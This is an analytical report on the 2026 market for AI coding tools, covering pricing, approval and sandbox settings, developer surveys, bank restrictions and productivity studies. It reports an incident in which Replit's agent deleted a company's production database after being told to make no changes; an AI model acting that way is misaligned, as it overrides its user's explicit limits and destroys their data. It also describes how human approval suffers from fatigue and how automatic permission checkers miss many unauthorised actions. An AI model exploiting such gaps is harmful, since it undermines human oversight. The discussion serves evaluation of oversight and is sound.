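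Metering lets GitHub recover more of that cost, but a customer who uses only suggestions may still be more profitable than one who uses agents. Both pay $10 for Copilot Pro. The agent user can consume $15 of model usage at list prices before paying more, while the suggestion user uses none of those credits. GitHub therefore earns more from the suggestion user unless suggestions are expensive to run. Agent users can become more profitable once they buy extra credits, depending on how far below list price GitHub pays for models.

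Menlo's finding that companies spend $1.70 on using AI for every dollar that goes into developing models doesn't settle the matter either. It compares revenue with development costs and leaves out the cost of running the models, which is the largest difference between an agent and a suggestion tool. It also combines coding with every other use of AI.

### Whether vendors charge for control

Claude Code and Copilot's command-line agent both include approvals. Copilot's credits pay for tokens, so approving a command costs nothing in itself.

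Approvals can still change what the same agent costs to run. If a developer takes so long to answer that the cached text expires, the agent has to store it again. Halfway through the session in the example, that would add about 14 cents to a total of 67 cents. But a developer who stops an agent from following a bad plan can save more than that.

Companies also get many controls with their seats. *March '26 enterprise roundup* (2026), a summary of GitHub's updates, describes session logs for agents, lists of approved tools and administrator roles that companies can delegate. GitHub added company, department and individual budgets along with metered billing. In October it let administrators decide whether people with outside licences can request an AI code review, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). Seat prices stayed at $19 and $39 while GitHub added these controls.

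The price list gives a rough idea of what company features cost as a group. A Business seat costs $9 more than Copilot Pro and includes $4 more in credits, so the remaining $5 pays for central administration, pooling and other company features. Enterprise costs the same as Pro+ but includes $31 less in credits. It costs $20 more than Business and includes $20 more in credits, so a company that uses all its credits gets Enterprise's other features free.

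The $5 and $31 don't show how much extra buyers pay for control. Companies may be willing to pay more than individuals for the same software, and the seats include contract terms and management tools unrelated to approving an agent's actions. These plans also all include the agent, so a company that pays more for policies is paying to manage autonomous tools. That doesn't mean it would pay more for a tool that can't act.

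Many of the new controls limit spending rather than what an agent does. The Indiana Office of Technology, which manages Copilot for the state government, limits each agency to the credits its own seats contribute. It can also set an agency's extra budget to zero, so that work stops when the credits run out. An agency could use this to prevent large bills and still let its coding agents run without approvals.

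GitHub does charge by use for one kind of check, its automated code review. A review costs about $0.25 on average at the lowest level of effort, $1.50 at the middle level and $10 at the highest. GitHub made the middle level the default from 28 September 2026, and a review at that level costs more than twice as much as the example session that produced the code. But companies that buy it are paying for another AI system to look for mistakes, which may help a person decide whether to merge the code but doesn't give that person more decisions to make.

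GitHub has made chat without an agent harder to choose on its website. GitHub (2026) announced in August that it would merge Copilot Chat on the website and in its mobile app with the cloud agent, no earlier than 28 September. One policy, on by default, would govern all of them, and a company that turned it off would lose the chat as well. If GitHub had expected to earn much from customers who wanted chat without an agent, it would have had a reason to keep the two separate. But maintaining one product is also cheaper, so the merger shows only that GitHub did not think this demand was worth the extra work.

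Buyers seem to value some forms of control. Tully and colleagues include approval of proposed changes, shown line by line, among the features that helped Cursor win customers from Copilot. The other features made the tool more capable: a better understanding of the whole project, edits across several files and commands in ordinary language. Because Cursor offered more control and more capability together, its success doesn't show how much buyers valued either one. The same report describes coding users as "quite price-insensitive" and willing to pay more for performance, but this is among its predictions and concerns only performance.

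Neither of the two closest things to a direct test shows whether buyers pay extra for control, because cost affects both. Tabnine's plan without agents was $20 cheaper, but it was also less capable and cost less to run. The Cody customer who offered to pay more was worried about the price of Cody's replacement.

A vendor could run a better test by offering new customers the same agent at randomly chosen prices and charging some of them extra for approvals. The share who paid extra would show how much customers valued approvals. To tell whether they wanted to make decisions themselves or to avoid mistakes, the vendor would also need to offer an automatic check that caught errors as well as customers' approvals did.

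Approvals are free, so their main drawback for developers is the time they take. Someone who approves 20 actions a day and spends 15 seconds on each uses 5 minutes a day. At $60 an hour, that is worth $100 over 20 working days, as much as Copilot's most expensive individual plan. A developer who turns approvals off has decided that they aren't worth the time, but one who keeps them on by choice may value control quite highly, even though no price list shows it.

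## How much independence developers give their agents

The settings developers choose might show how much they value control, which prices don't show. Offered autonomy is the most a product can do without asking, and granted autonomy is how much of that a developer allows. Granted autonomy is a better measure of demand because price hardly affects it. Offered autonomy is nearly useless for this purpose, since Claude Code and Codex both let any buyer turn approvals off.

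Approval settings are an imperfect measure of how much control developers keep. Many people never change the default, some employers choose the setting for their developers, and a developer who approves every request without reading it has very little control. Even so, the 2026 evidence suggests that many developers have given up control over individual commands while keeping control over plans, finished code and running systems.

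### What the settings do

A permission mode determines whether an agent asks before it acts. A sandbox is an isolated workspace that limits what the agent's actions can reach. The settings below come mostly from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code and from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, which covers Codex. The last column shows how each setting applies when the agent runs the shop's failing test, fixes it and runs it again.

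| Setting | Example | What the agent does without asking | Approvals for the failing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only planning | Claude Code's plan mode | Reads the project and writes a plan | 1, for the plan |
| Approval per action | Claude Code's Manual mode | Reads files | 3 |
| Approval list | Manual mode with the test command allowed | Reads files and runs the test | 1, for the edit |
| Automatic approval | Claude Code's auto mode | Whatever a second model does not block | 0 |
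| Isolated workspace | Codex's default sandbox | Edits files and runs commands in the project folder, without network access | 0 |
| Review before merging | Copilot cloud agent | Everything up to the pull request | 0, then a decision to merge |
| No checks | Claude Code's bypass mode | Nearly everything | 0 |

The first row assumes the developer lets the agent carry out the approved plan in auto mode. Four of the settings require no approvals during the work, but their risks differ. In Codex's default sandbox, a mistaken deletion can damage only the project folder and temporary files, while in bypass mode it could reach other files on the machine.

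Developers can combine these settings. Codex's automatic reviewer, Auto-review, examines only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Claude Code's auto mode affects approvals and also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A developer who turns it on only to reduce prompts about shell commands may therefore also be asked less often what they meant.

### How the defaults moved

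By August 2025, Codex could by default read files, make edits and run commands in the working directory without asking, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025). OpenAI's 2026 documentation describes the same default for folders under version control, where edits are easier to undo, and recommends read-only mode for other folders. By default, a person still answers requests to leave the sandbox, because Auto-review, which OpenAI added in April 2026, is optional.

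Claude Code was much stricter until the summer of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it still asked by default before every file write and shell command when auto mode was previewed on 24 March. Auto mode became available to everyone on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and by late November it was the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode.

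Anthropic has also made auto mode cheaper and easier to turn on. It stopped charging most subscribers for the extra tokens used by the automatic check. It asks many people who had set a different default whether they want to switch, and Manual mode's prompt for shell commands now includes an option that approves the command and turns on auto mode. Cursor moved in the opposite direction in 2025, when it switched to a list of permitted commands.

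Claude Code's switch to auto mode as the default in August 2026 also changed how usage records can be interpreted. Before then, users who worked without approvals had usually chosen to, but those who kept approvals might never have looked at the setting. Now, staying in auto mode is weak evidence of a preference, while going back to Manual is a deliberate choice. The share of users who went back would be one of the best measures of demand for step-by-step control, but Anthropic's announcements don't include it.

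### What developers say they allow

Developers seem cautious about giving agents independence. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 pulse survey, 63 percent of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60 percent said they blocked agents from making changes without approval. Claude Code and Copilot's command-line agent both asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the 60 percent may just never have changed the setting.

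The same survey found that 69 percent currently used a single agent (the text of the post gives 68 percent). Stack Overflow describes this as a preference for predictable setups, but the question was about current use, not preference. The figure is also weak evidence of how much control developers keep, since a developer can leave one agent unsupervised for hours or watch three closely.

Developers' use of AI varies more clearly by type of task. In Stack Overflow's full 2026 survey, 67 percent used AI to generate code in areas they knew well and 61 percent used it for debugging, but only 20 percent used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which serve real customers. Mistakes in coding and debugging are usually easier to catch before they affect anyone.

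The survey also asked how much people trusted the output of AI tools or agents. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives the answers of 14,304 respondents:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
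| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports a huge increase in trust, from 31 percent in 2025 to 87 percent in 2026, but the two figures come from different questions. The 87 percent combines the four 2026 answers that express some trust. In 2025, people rated their trust in the accuracy of AI output on a scale from high trust to high distrust, with no conditions attached. A developer who doubts AI's accuracy and therefore checks everything would have counted as distrustful in 2025, but could choose the first answer in the table in 2026 and count as trusting.

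The result depends on which answers count as trust. If only the two answers about "many tasks" count, the 2026 figure is 23 percent, lower than the 31 percent. Trust may well have risen, since far more people now use agents, but these two questions can't show it.

The most common answer was that trust depends on easy verification, which doesn't favour one kind of tool. A suggestion is easy to verify because it is short, but an agent's work can also be easy to verify if the project has good tests and the change is small. People who want to check the result could do so at every step or once at the end.

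### What usage records add

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

Anthropic thinks the gradual rise suggests that people come to trust the tool. Some of the rise may instead reflect who keeps using Claude Code. If people who like to delegate use it more, they will make up a larger share of users at higher session counts, and the average will rise even if nobody changes their habits.

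Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between one human message and the agent's next stop. The beginners' rate is close to the 4.5 percent that Baumann and colleagues found among open-source developers. Anthropic argues that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

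People also interrupt agents for reasons other than regaining control. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, the person was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent, the person already had enough help to continue alone.

Most turns are also short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, so the developer typically had a chance to respond within a minute. Only the longest turns grew much. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in the autumn and more than 45 minutes by early January.

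Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But that figure measures how long a human would need, while turn length measures how long the model runs. A model that finishes a five-hour task in 20 minutes would produce a short turn even if it were using all its ability. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two numbers are not directly comparable, so they can't be used to measure the gap.

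People seem to oversee agents less on complex tasks than on simple ones. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. If so, some developers who appear to want agents to have more autonomy on complex tasks may just lack the time to supervise them.

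AI can also write most of an organisation's code without working independently. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 75 percent of new code across Google and that human developers then reviewed it.

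DeepMind's figure implies that roughly one change in eight went through without human steering. It doesn't measure how much steering the others received, since a single corrective message and a day of joint work would presumably both count. We also can't compare it with the 35 percent of Cursor's pull requests that came from background agents, because a person can steer a background agent through many turns.

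### Whether approval is control or habit

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In March the figure was 93 percent, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributed the rate to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't show that developers approve prompts without reading them, because most commands are harmless. If 2 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.8 percent, almost the same as the 100 percent approved by someone who never reads a prompt. OpenAI's Auto-review, a program that can't get tired, approves around 99 percent of the requests it examines. A 3 percent refusal rate isn't trivial either, since a developer who answers 50 prompts in a day would refuse one or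 two.

Anthropic funded an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of such commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence of fatigue.

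Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so also requiring their approval would have added very little safety in this test, raising the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that confirmation fatigue is real but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11 percent. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks.

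In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, university researchers Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents skipped close review more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the risk evidently doesn't ensure close review, although heavy users may hear about more incidents and see more approval prompts. The respondents were recruited through LinkedIn, referrals and the paid survey platform Prolific, so they don't represent developers in general.

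Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. How much independence the practitioners gave an agent depended on how risky the action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and that tools shouldn't treat them as a stable preference. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of those that overstepped.

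Many Claude Code users had turned off some or all approval prompts before the default changed. In Anthropic's records, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent allowed commands that start a programming language, which can do almost anything. If those are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave up most of their control over commands, but if they are percentages of rule writers, only about half did, or a quarter of all active users.

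The same users paid much more attention to plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude presented for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a shell command because it describes what the agent would do and why. Rejecting a plan also changes the whole approach, whereas refusing a command blocks one action and the agent may try to reach the same goal another way. Similarly, developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for.

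Many developers approve each command largely out of habit, but they often exercise real control when they reject a plan, interrupt a turn or review finished code. The number of approvals a developer gives is therefore a poor measure of how much they value control. A developer who turns off command approvals but reads every changed line may value it more than one who routinely approves every command.

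### Adjustable autonomy and the end of approvals

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the best-known case for letting users choose how much independence to give an agent. In a talk that Metacast's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) dates to June 2025, he proposed an "autonomy slider", a control that lets the user set this for each task. Latent Space's recap lists the slider's positions in Cursor at the time, from Tab completion, through edits to selected code and chat, to the full agent. Cursor quotes the idea in its marketing.

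The argument is that a model can produce code much faster than a person can verify it, so a good product should help the person check quickly and give them only as much code as they can check. Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?* describes this as a loop between generation and verification, and lists displays of changed lines as one way to speed it up. Karpathy compared the ideal product to the Iron Man suit, which strengthens its wearer and can sometimes act alone.

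Karpathy later said that looking at agents' code sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack", because it worked but was bloated, repetitive and brittle. These flaws explain why he still checks it. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, concludes that judging quality remains the developer's job for now, but sees no fundamental reason why AI companies couldn't train models to do it. If they did, developers would have one less reason to limit their agents' independence.

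Developers may change how much autonomy they give their agents less often than the idea of an autonomy slider implies. Wu and colleagues found that granted autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities, which suggests that many people choose a level and mostly keep it. A survey of 448 Microsoft developers by Choudhuri and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues cite, found that the autonomy developers would accept did vary by task. Both findings can be right, because the Microsoft survey asked what developers would accept, while Wu and colleagues asked what they already grant.

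Even if developers do want a slider to control how independently an agent works, that is evidence that suggestions will survive as a feature and step-by-step work as a habit, not that suggestion-only products will survive.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, OpenAI's Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that the need for manual approvals is temporary. They say frequent prompts make people less safe, because frustrated users write overly broad rules or switch to full access, where no sandbox limits the agent. Prompts also make long tasks impractical, since the agent may stop every few minutes to wait. With Auto-review, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The researchers want agents to have the same level of permissions as employees, and suggest this could be possible as soon as late 2026.

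Automatic checks are not yet reliable enough to make human review unnecessary. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code wrongly approved 54 to 93 percent of actions the user had not authorised. This is compatible with auto mode's 89 percent in Anthropic's experiment, because an action can exceed a request without being obviously dangerous. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

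More reliable agents might not end the demand for control either. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible changes. Willison likewise wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. These controls don't require approval of individual commands, so they could remain in demand after command approvals disappear.

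The comparison with employees also suggests that some human control will last. Many companies let programmers run commands freely on their work computers but require a colleague to review code before it is merged. They also restrict who can change the production system. An agent with an employee's permissions would face the same limits.

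## Which buyers want less autonomy, and why

Some industries, programming communities and large employers use agents less than the rest of the market. The restrictions they have made public mostly concern where code goes, who may use an agent and who approves finished work. A company can use an agent and still meet all of these restrictions, so they create little demand for suggestion-only or chat-only assistants.

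### Control of data and control of action

Control over data (where code goes and who stores it) is separate from control over action (deciding step by step what a tool does), though "control" in a sales pitch can mean either. Eran Yahav, a co-founder of Tabnine, said in 2026 that regulated organisations in particular need "high levels of control over data, access, and infrastructure choices", none of which requires a person to approve each edit.

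Suppose a bank does not allow its code to leave its own network. A suggestion tool that runs in a vendor's cloud cannot change anything by itself, but it would break this rule as soon as a developer started typing, because it sends the surrounding code to the vendor. The rule would allow an agent that runs on the bank's own servers, even if it edits files and runs tests for an hour without approval.

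| | Code stays with the customer | Code goes to a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides each step | Tabnine's completions and chat on a disconnected network | Copilot's suggestions |
| The agent can act alone | Tabnine's agents on a disconnected network | Devin in Cognition's cloud |

IBM sells an agent for the same kind of buyer. In *IBM Bob expands to self-hosted environments for sensitive and mission-critical enterprise software*, Mishra and Sundaresan (2026) announced that customers could run IBM's agent, Bob, on their own machines, including ones with no outside connection. Their example is a bank that keeps work on its core systems in-house and uses an outside model for less sensitive work. The bank's developers would use the same core agent for both.

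The Japanese bank MUFG got control of its data without giving up a coding agent, although it does not own the servers. FinWave Japan's *MUFG、AWSと生成AI活用を加速、全従業員が使いこなす「AIネイティブ企業」へ* (2026) reports that the bank set up access to AI models through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service, in a way that meets its data-privacy and security requirements. Its developers use Claude Code through that service.

Goldman Sachs may go further. AI Magazine (2026) reports that the bank runs a set of agentic tools in its own data centres and has deployed Devin across its 12,000 developers. It is unclear which hosting option Goldman uses for Devin, so Devin may not run in those data centres. Cognition describes two options for companies, a shared cloud and an isolated environment for a single customer, and it runs the machines in both. *Devin AI Cloud*, a guide on another vendor's site, mentions a third option that customers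 manage themselves.

Strict data control can still lead to less autonomy because it limits the choice of models. IBM lists Nvidia's Nemotron and Poolside's Laguna among the models Bob supports for fully self-hosted use. Claude, Gemini and GPT models are available only through an outside service. A weaker model is a bigger problem for an agent than for a suggestion tool, since one early mistake can spoil a long task. A buyer with a disconnected network may delay adopting agents even if it doesn't want to approve each step.

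### Who uses agents less

Stack Overflow's April 2026 pulse survey found large differences between industries in daily agent use. But it had only about 1,100 respondents across at least 13 industries, so some groups must have been small. The last column below shows the approximate 95 percent margin of error if each industry had 50 respondents, a number assumed for illustration.

| Industry | Daily agent use | Range with 50 respondents |
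|---|---|---|
| Energy | 17% | 7–27% |
| Computer systems design and services | 28% | 16–40% |
| Banking and financial services | 31% | 18–44% |
| Government | 35% | 22–48% |
| Healthcare | 36% | 23–49% |
| Fintech | 55% | 41–69% |

With groups of that size, the gap between energy and fintech would probably be real, but the gap between energy and banking could easily be due to chance. Comparing only the highest and lowest of 13 industries also exaggerates the differences.

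Regulation doesn't explain the order well. Government and healthcare reported slightly more daily use than computer systems design or retail (31 percent). Fintech companies handle money and personal data, as banks do, but they reported the most daily use of any industry. Banks tend to be older and larger, with more old software and slower purchasing, which may matter as much as regulation.

The evidence is better on differences between programming languages, because JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 developers. In that survey, developers who mainly use C or C++ wrote 38 percent of their code without AI, compared with about 27 percent for all developers. Agents wrote 54 to 55 percent of the code for those who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript.

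JetBrains doesn't explain the difference. C and C++ are common in operating systems, games and devices such as car controllers, where a test may need special hardware and an error can corrupt memory. Some of that software also needs safety certification. But the 38 percent is code written with no AI, so these developers may be using less of every kind of AI, and the figure is not evidence that they want a suggestion tool.

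Heavy reliance on agents is about half as common in Europe as in East Asia. The same caution applies here, because Europeans could be using suggestions instead, writing more code by hand, or working in industries that adopt agents slowly.

Large companies differ from others mainly in which product they use. In January 2026, 40 percent of developers in companies with more than 5,000 employees used GitHub Copilot at work, compared with 29 percent of all developers, according to JetBrains. This fits slow purchasing, since a company that has already approved Copilot can add its agents without approving another supplier. It doesn't show that large companies prefer suggestions, because Copilot includes agents, though some of the 40 percent probably had employers who kept those agents switched off.

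### Suppliers of private deployment

Tabnine shows how the two kinds of control affect price, because it sold private deployment both with and without agents. Its price pages changed several times:

| Date | Plan | Monthly price per user | Agents | Private deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Enterprise | $39 | For particular jobs, such as writing tests | Yes |
| February 2026 | Agentic Platform | $59 | Yes | Yes |
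| Spring 2026 | Code Assistant Platform | $39 | No | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | Agentic Platform | $59 | Yes | Yes |

According to Tabnine, its Enterprise plan in 2025 added private deployment and other features to a cheaper plan, so customers paid more for control of their data. The plan also added agents, so we can't tell from its price how much of the extra cost was for that control.

Tabnine's two plans in spring 2026 differed by $20 per developer per month, or $48,000 a year for 200 developers. The extra money paid mainly for agents and a detailed map of the customer's systems. Model use was charged separately. On either plan, customers who supplied their own model had unlimited use, and the others paid the model provider's prices plus 5 percent. Customers therefore paid for an agent's heavier model use either through Tabnine's usage charges or through their own model costs.

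Tabnine described human oversight of its agents as optional, so buyers who wanted to approve an agent's work could do so on the $59 plan and did not need the cheaper one.

Tabnine's return to offering a plan without agents is the best sign that some restricted buyers wanted a constrained assistant. In February, Tabnine listed only its $59 agentic plan. A few months later it had added a cheaper plan without agents, presumably to win or keep customers who would not pay $59. CostBench (2026), a price tracker, still listed both plans in September. But the lower price could have attracted those customers even if they had nothing against agents.

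Tricentis, which bought Tabnine, seems to have valued Tabnine's private deployment more than its constrained product. At the time of the purchase, Tricentis listed the ability to run on disconnected networks among the capabilities it would use for its own testing agents.

Tabnine also had more competition by then. Amplifying (2026), a research group that tracks coding agents, profiled 13 agents in August, three of which customers could host themselves. Its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) lists five among 15 in November. Self-hosted agents were still scarce, but each new one weakens the advantage that constrained assistants have with buyers who need self-hosting.

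### What employers forbid and require

The best-documented restriction in 2026 is at Goldman Sachs, which in October limited Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools largely to engineers and "strats", its quantitative developers. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Goldman Sachs* that traders and bankers had used the tools for months, for example to monitor clients' trades. The bank's technology chief had praised this kind of work in July. Goldman had adopted Devin in 2025 and considered using thousands of copies of it, according to Fortune (2025).

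Goldman's reasons were productivity and risk management, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). Cornelißen finds this explanation thin and thinks the problem lies more in the bank's rules and training.

Goldman's restriction did not create customers for constrained assistants, because it limits who can use the tools rather than how much the tools can do. Engineers, who write most of the bank's important software, kept their agents. Traders lost GitHub's tools along with Claude Code and received no internal replacement. A suggestion tool would have been a poor substitute anyway, because someone who can't program also can't judge a suggested line of code.

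Citi limits what the coding agent Devin can do. When the bank began giving Devin to its 40,000 developers, it did not allow the agent to deploy code, according to American Banker's *Citi is rolling out agentic AI to its 40,000 developers*. Devin's changes go through automated tests and human review before a developer accepts them, and the agent can take code only from Citi's own repositories. David Griffiths, Citi's chief technology officer, said the bank did not want people to have to guess what agents would do. He also said Citi still believed in Copilot, which it had started rolling out about a year earlier.

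These limits don't apply to every Devin user. Amplifying looked at 268 merged pull requests in major public projects and found that most of Devin's were self-merged, whereas at Citi a person has to review the agent's work. The difference comes from the customer's rules, so Citi didn't need to buy a less capable product.

Other banks have chosen different rules. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they commit, according to PYMNTS. BNY runs more than 400 AI-enabled tools through Eliza, a central platform it governs. Neither bank's rule requires approval of individual steps.

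Safety certification and the training of junior developers are plausible reasons to restrict agents, but the evidence that employers act on them is weak. Rivian and Volkswagen's joint venture, which makes car software, bought Windsurf for interactive work and Devin for background work, according to Cognition's *How Rivian and VW's Joint Venture Uses AI to Ship the Future*. But the executive quoted there runs infotainment and connectivity, where safety rules are usually lighter than for brakes or steering. JetBrains found that about a quarter of senior developers leave more than 80 percent of their code to agents, a larger share than among juniors. Employers may be limiting juniors' use of agents so that they learn, but juniors may also find it harder to specify a large task or check the result.

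Some employers push in the other direction. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in 2025 that he had given engineers a week to start using AI coding tools and fired some who had no good reason for not doing so. His order covered Copilot and Cursor, so it did not require agents. The Brazilian bank Itaú made Devin available to everyone there who works with technology, after nearly 1,000 developers had joined a waiting list. Cognition's *How Itaú Deployed AI Across the SDLC at Global-Finance Scale* reports that 75 percent of teams use it. This is a vendor's account of a successful customer, and employees with access may not be required to use Devin, but the figures show strong demand inside a large regulated bank.

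### Whether agent failures changed purchasing

The best-known coding-agent failure of 2025 did not visibly reduce demand for the product involved. In July, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, reported that the app builder Replit's agent had deleted his company's production database after he told it to make no changes. Between Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which had closed a few weeks earlier, and its April 2026 pulse survey, the share of respondents who had used Replit rose 22 percentage points to 27 percent, according to Stack Overflow's post. Use of Lovable, a rival, grew by the same amount.

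This comparison is crude because the two surveys reached different people, and many users of app builders are not professional developers. Replit might also have grown faster than Lovable without the incident. But it probably could not have grown that much if it had lost many customers.

Replit responded to the failure by offering more control within its own agent product. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a separation between test and production databases and said the company was working on a chat-only mode for planning. These changes make worried customers less likely to look for a separate chat assistant.

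Worries about security seem to have eased as agent use grew. Stack Overflow reports that between its 2025 survey and its April pulse survey, the share of people who strongly agreed that security was a barrier to using agents fell from 56 to 44 percent, and the share who said the same about accuracy fell from 57 to 47 percent. These figures are doubtful, because the post's breakdown by job title shows no group with more than 30 percent strongly agreeing about security. People who had recently taken up agents may also have been less worried to begin with, and the April survey can't reflect anything that happened later in 2026.

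Incidents may still affect purchases in ways that surveys miss. A company can delay a contract, allow fewer people to use an agent or insist on review before deployment, and still count as a customer. Goldman cited risk when it restricted its tools, but there is no public evidence that a particular failure prompted the decision.

### Late adopters or a lasting market

Most of these buyers look like late adopters of agents. Citi started with Copilot and added Devin about a year later. The energy industry had the lowest daily agent use in the April 2026 pulse survey, at 17 percent, but that was slightly higher than the 14 percent for all respondents in mid-2025. If both figures are roughly right, energy was about a year behind the average, and a delay that short can't support a separate market for long.

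The banks' limits on agents will probably outlast their delay in adopting them. Citi's ban on deployment, Deutsche Bank's rule on responsibility and MUFG's data requirements would still make sense if agents were much better. These limits favour vendors that offer private deployment, restricted access and good review tools, and those vendors can also sell agents.

A smaller group may keep buying constrained assistants. It could include companies that can't run a strong enough model on their disconnected networks, and teams that would seldom use an agent and find $20 a month per developer too much for one. Better self-hosted models would leave fewer such companies, and cheaper agents would leave fewer such teams. The only lasting market is buyers who would choose a constrained assistant over an agent with the same data protection and price. Tabnine's plans don't show whether such buyers exist,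 because its plan without agents was always cheaper.

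## Whether agents give buyers more value than suggestions do

Agents increase the amount of code developers produce more than suggestions do, but only a small part of that advantage shows up in finished software. Whether a buyer benefits overall depends heavily on how long people need to review the agent's work.

Agents could have spread without serving buyers any better than suggestion tools do. GitHub absorbed much of the cost of long agent sessions until June 2026, some employers ordered their developers to use AI, and companies often copy their competitors. If these factors explain the shift to agents, suggestion tools could recover once those factors fade. A recovery is much less likely if agents are worth more to buyers.

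### Agents in projects that already used AI

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) studied public GitHub projects using data up to November 2025. They dated each project's adoption of agents from its first agent-written pull request and kept only projects with at least ten such pull requests. In 401 of these projects, the agent was the first AI tool with visible evidence of use. Another 117 had configuration files for Copilot, Cursor or Windsurf before they adopted agents.

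The researchers compared each group with similar projects that had not adopted an agent, to separate the agent's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose monthly commits (saved sets of related changes) rise from 100 to 150 in projects with an agent and from 100 to 110 in similar projects without one. The researchers would then estimate that the agent raised commits by 36 percent, because 150 is 36 percent more than 110.

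| Average change after adopting an agent | Agent was the first visible AI tool | Project already used an AI editor or assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity of the code | +35% | +43% |

Agents therefore clearly sped up only the projects that seemed new to AI, while the code became harder to follow in both groups. The results for the 117 projects are much less certain, because the group is small and had only 73 comparison projects. Given the standard errors, the true change in commits could be anywhere from a 14 percent fall to a 23 percent rise, and the increase in warnings could be due to chance. Complexity in those projects was already elevated two months before they adopted an agent, so the agent can't have caused all of the increase.

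The study does not cleanly compare suggestions with agents. Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf all had agents by 2025, so some of the 117 projects may already have been using one agent when they added another. Developers in the other 401 may have been accepting suggestions for years without leaving any record of it. The study is better evidence that each additional AI tool brings less benefit than the one before.

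### Completion and agents in the same data

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared the kinds of tool more directly. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's internal records of who used Copilot. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because developers active at the same time might have been using AI privately. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

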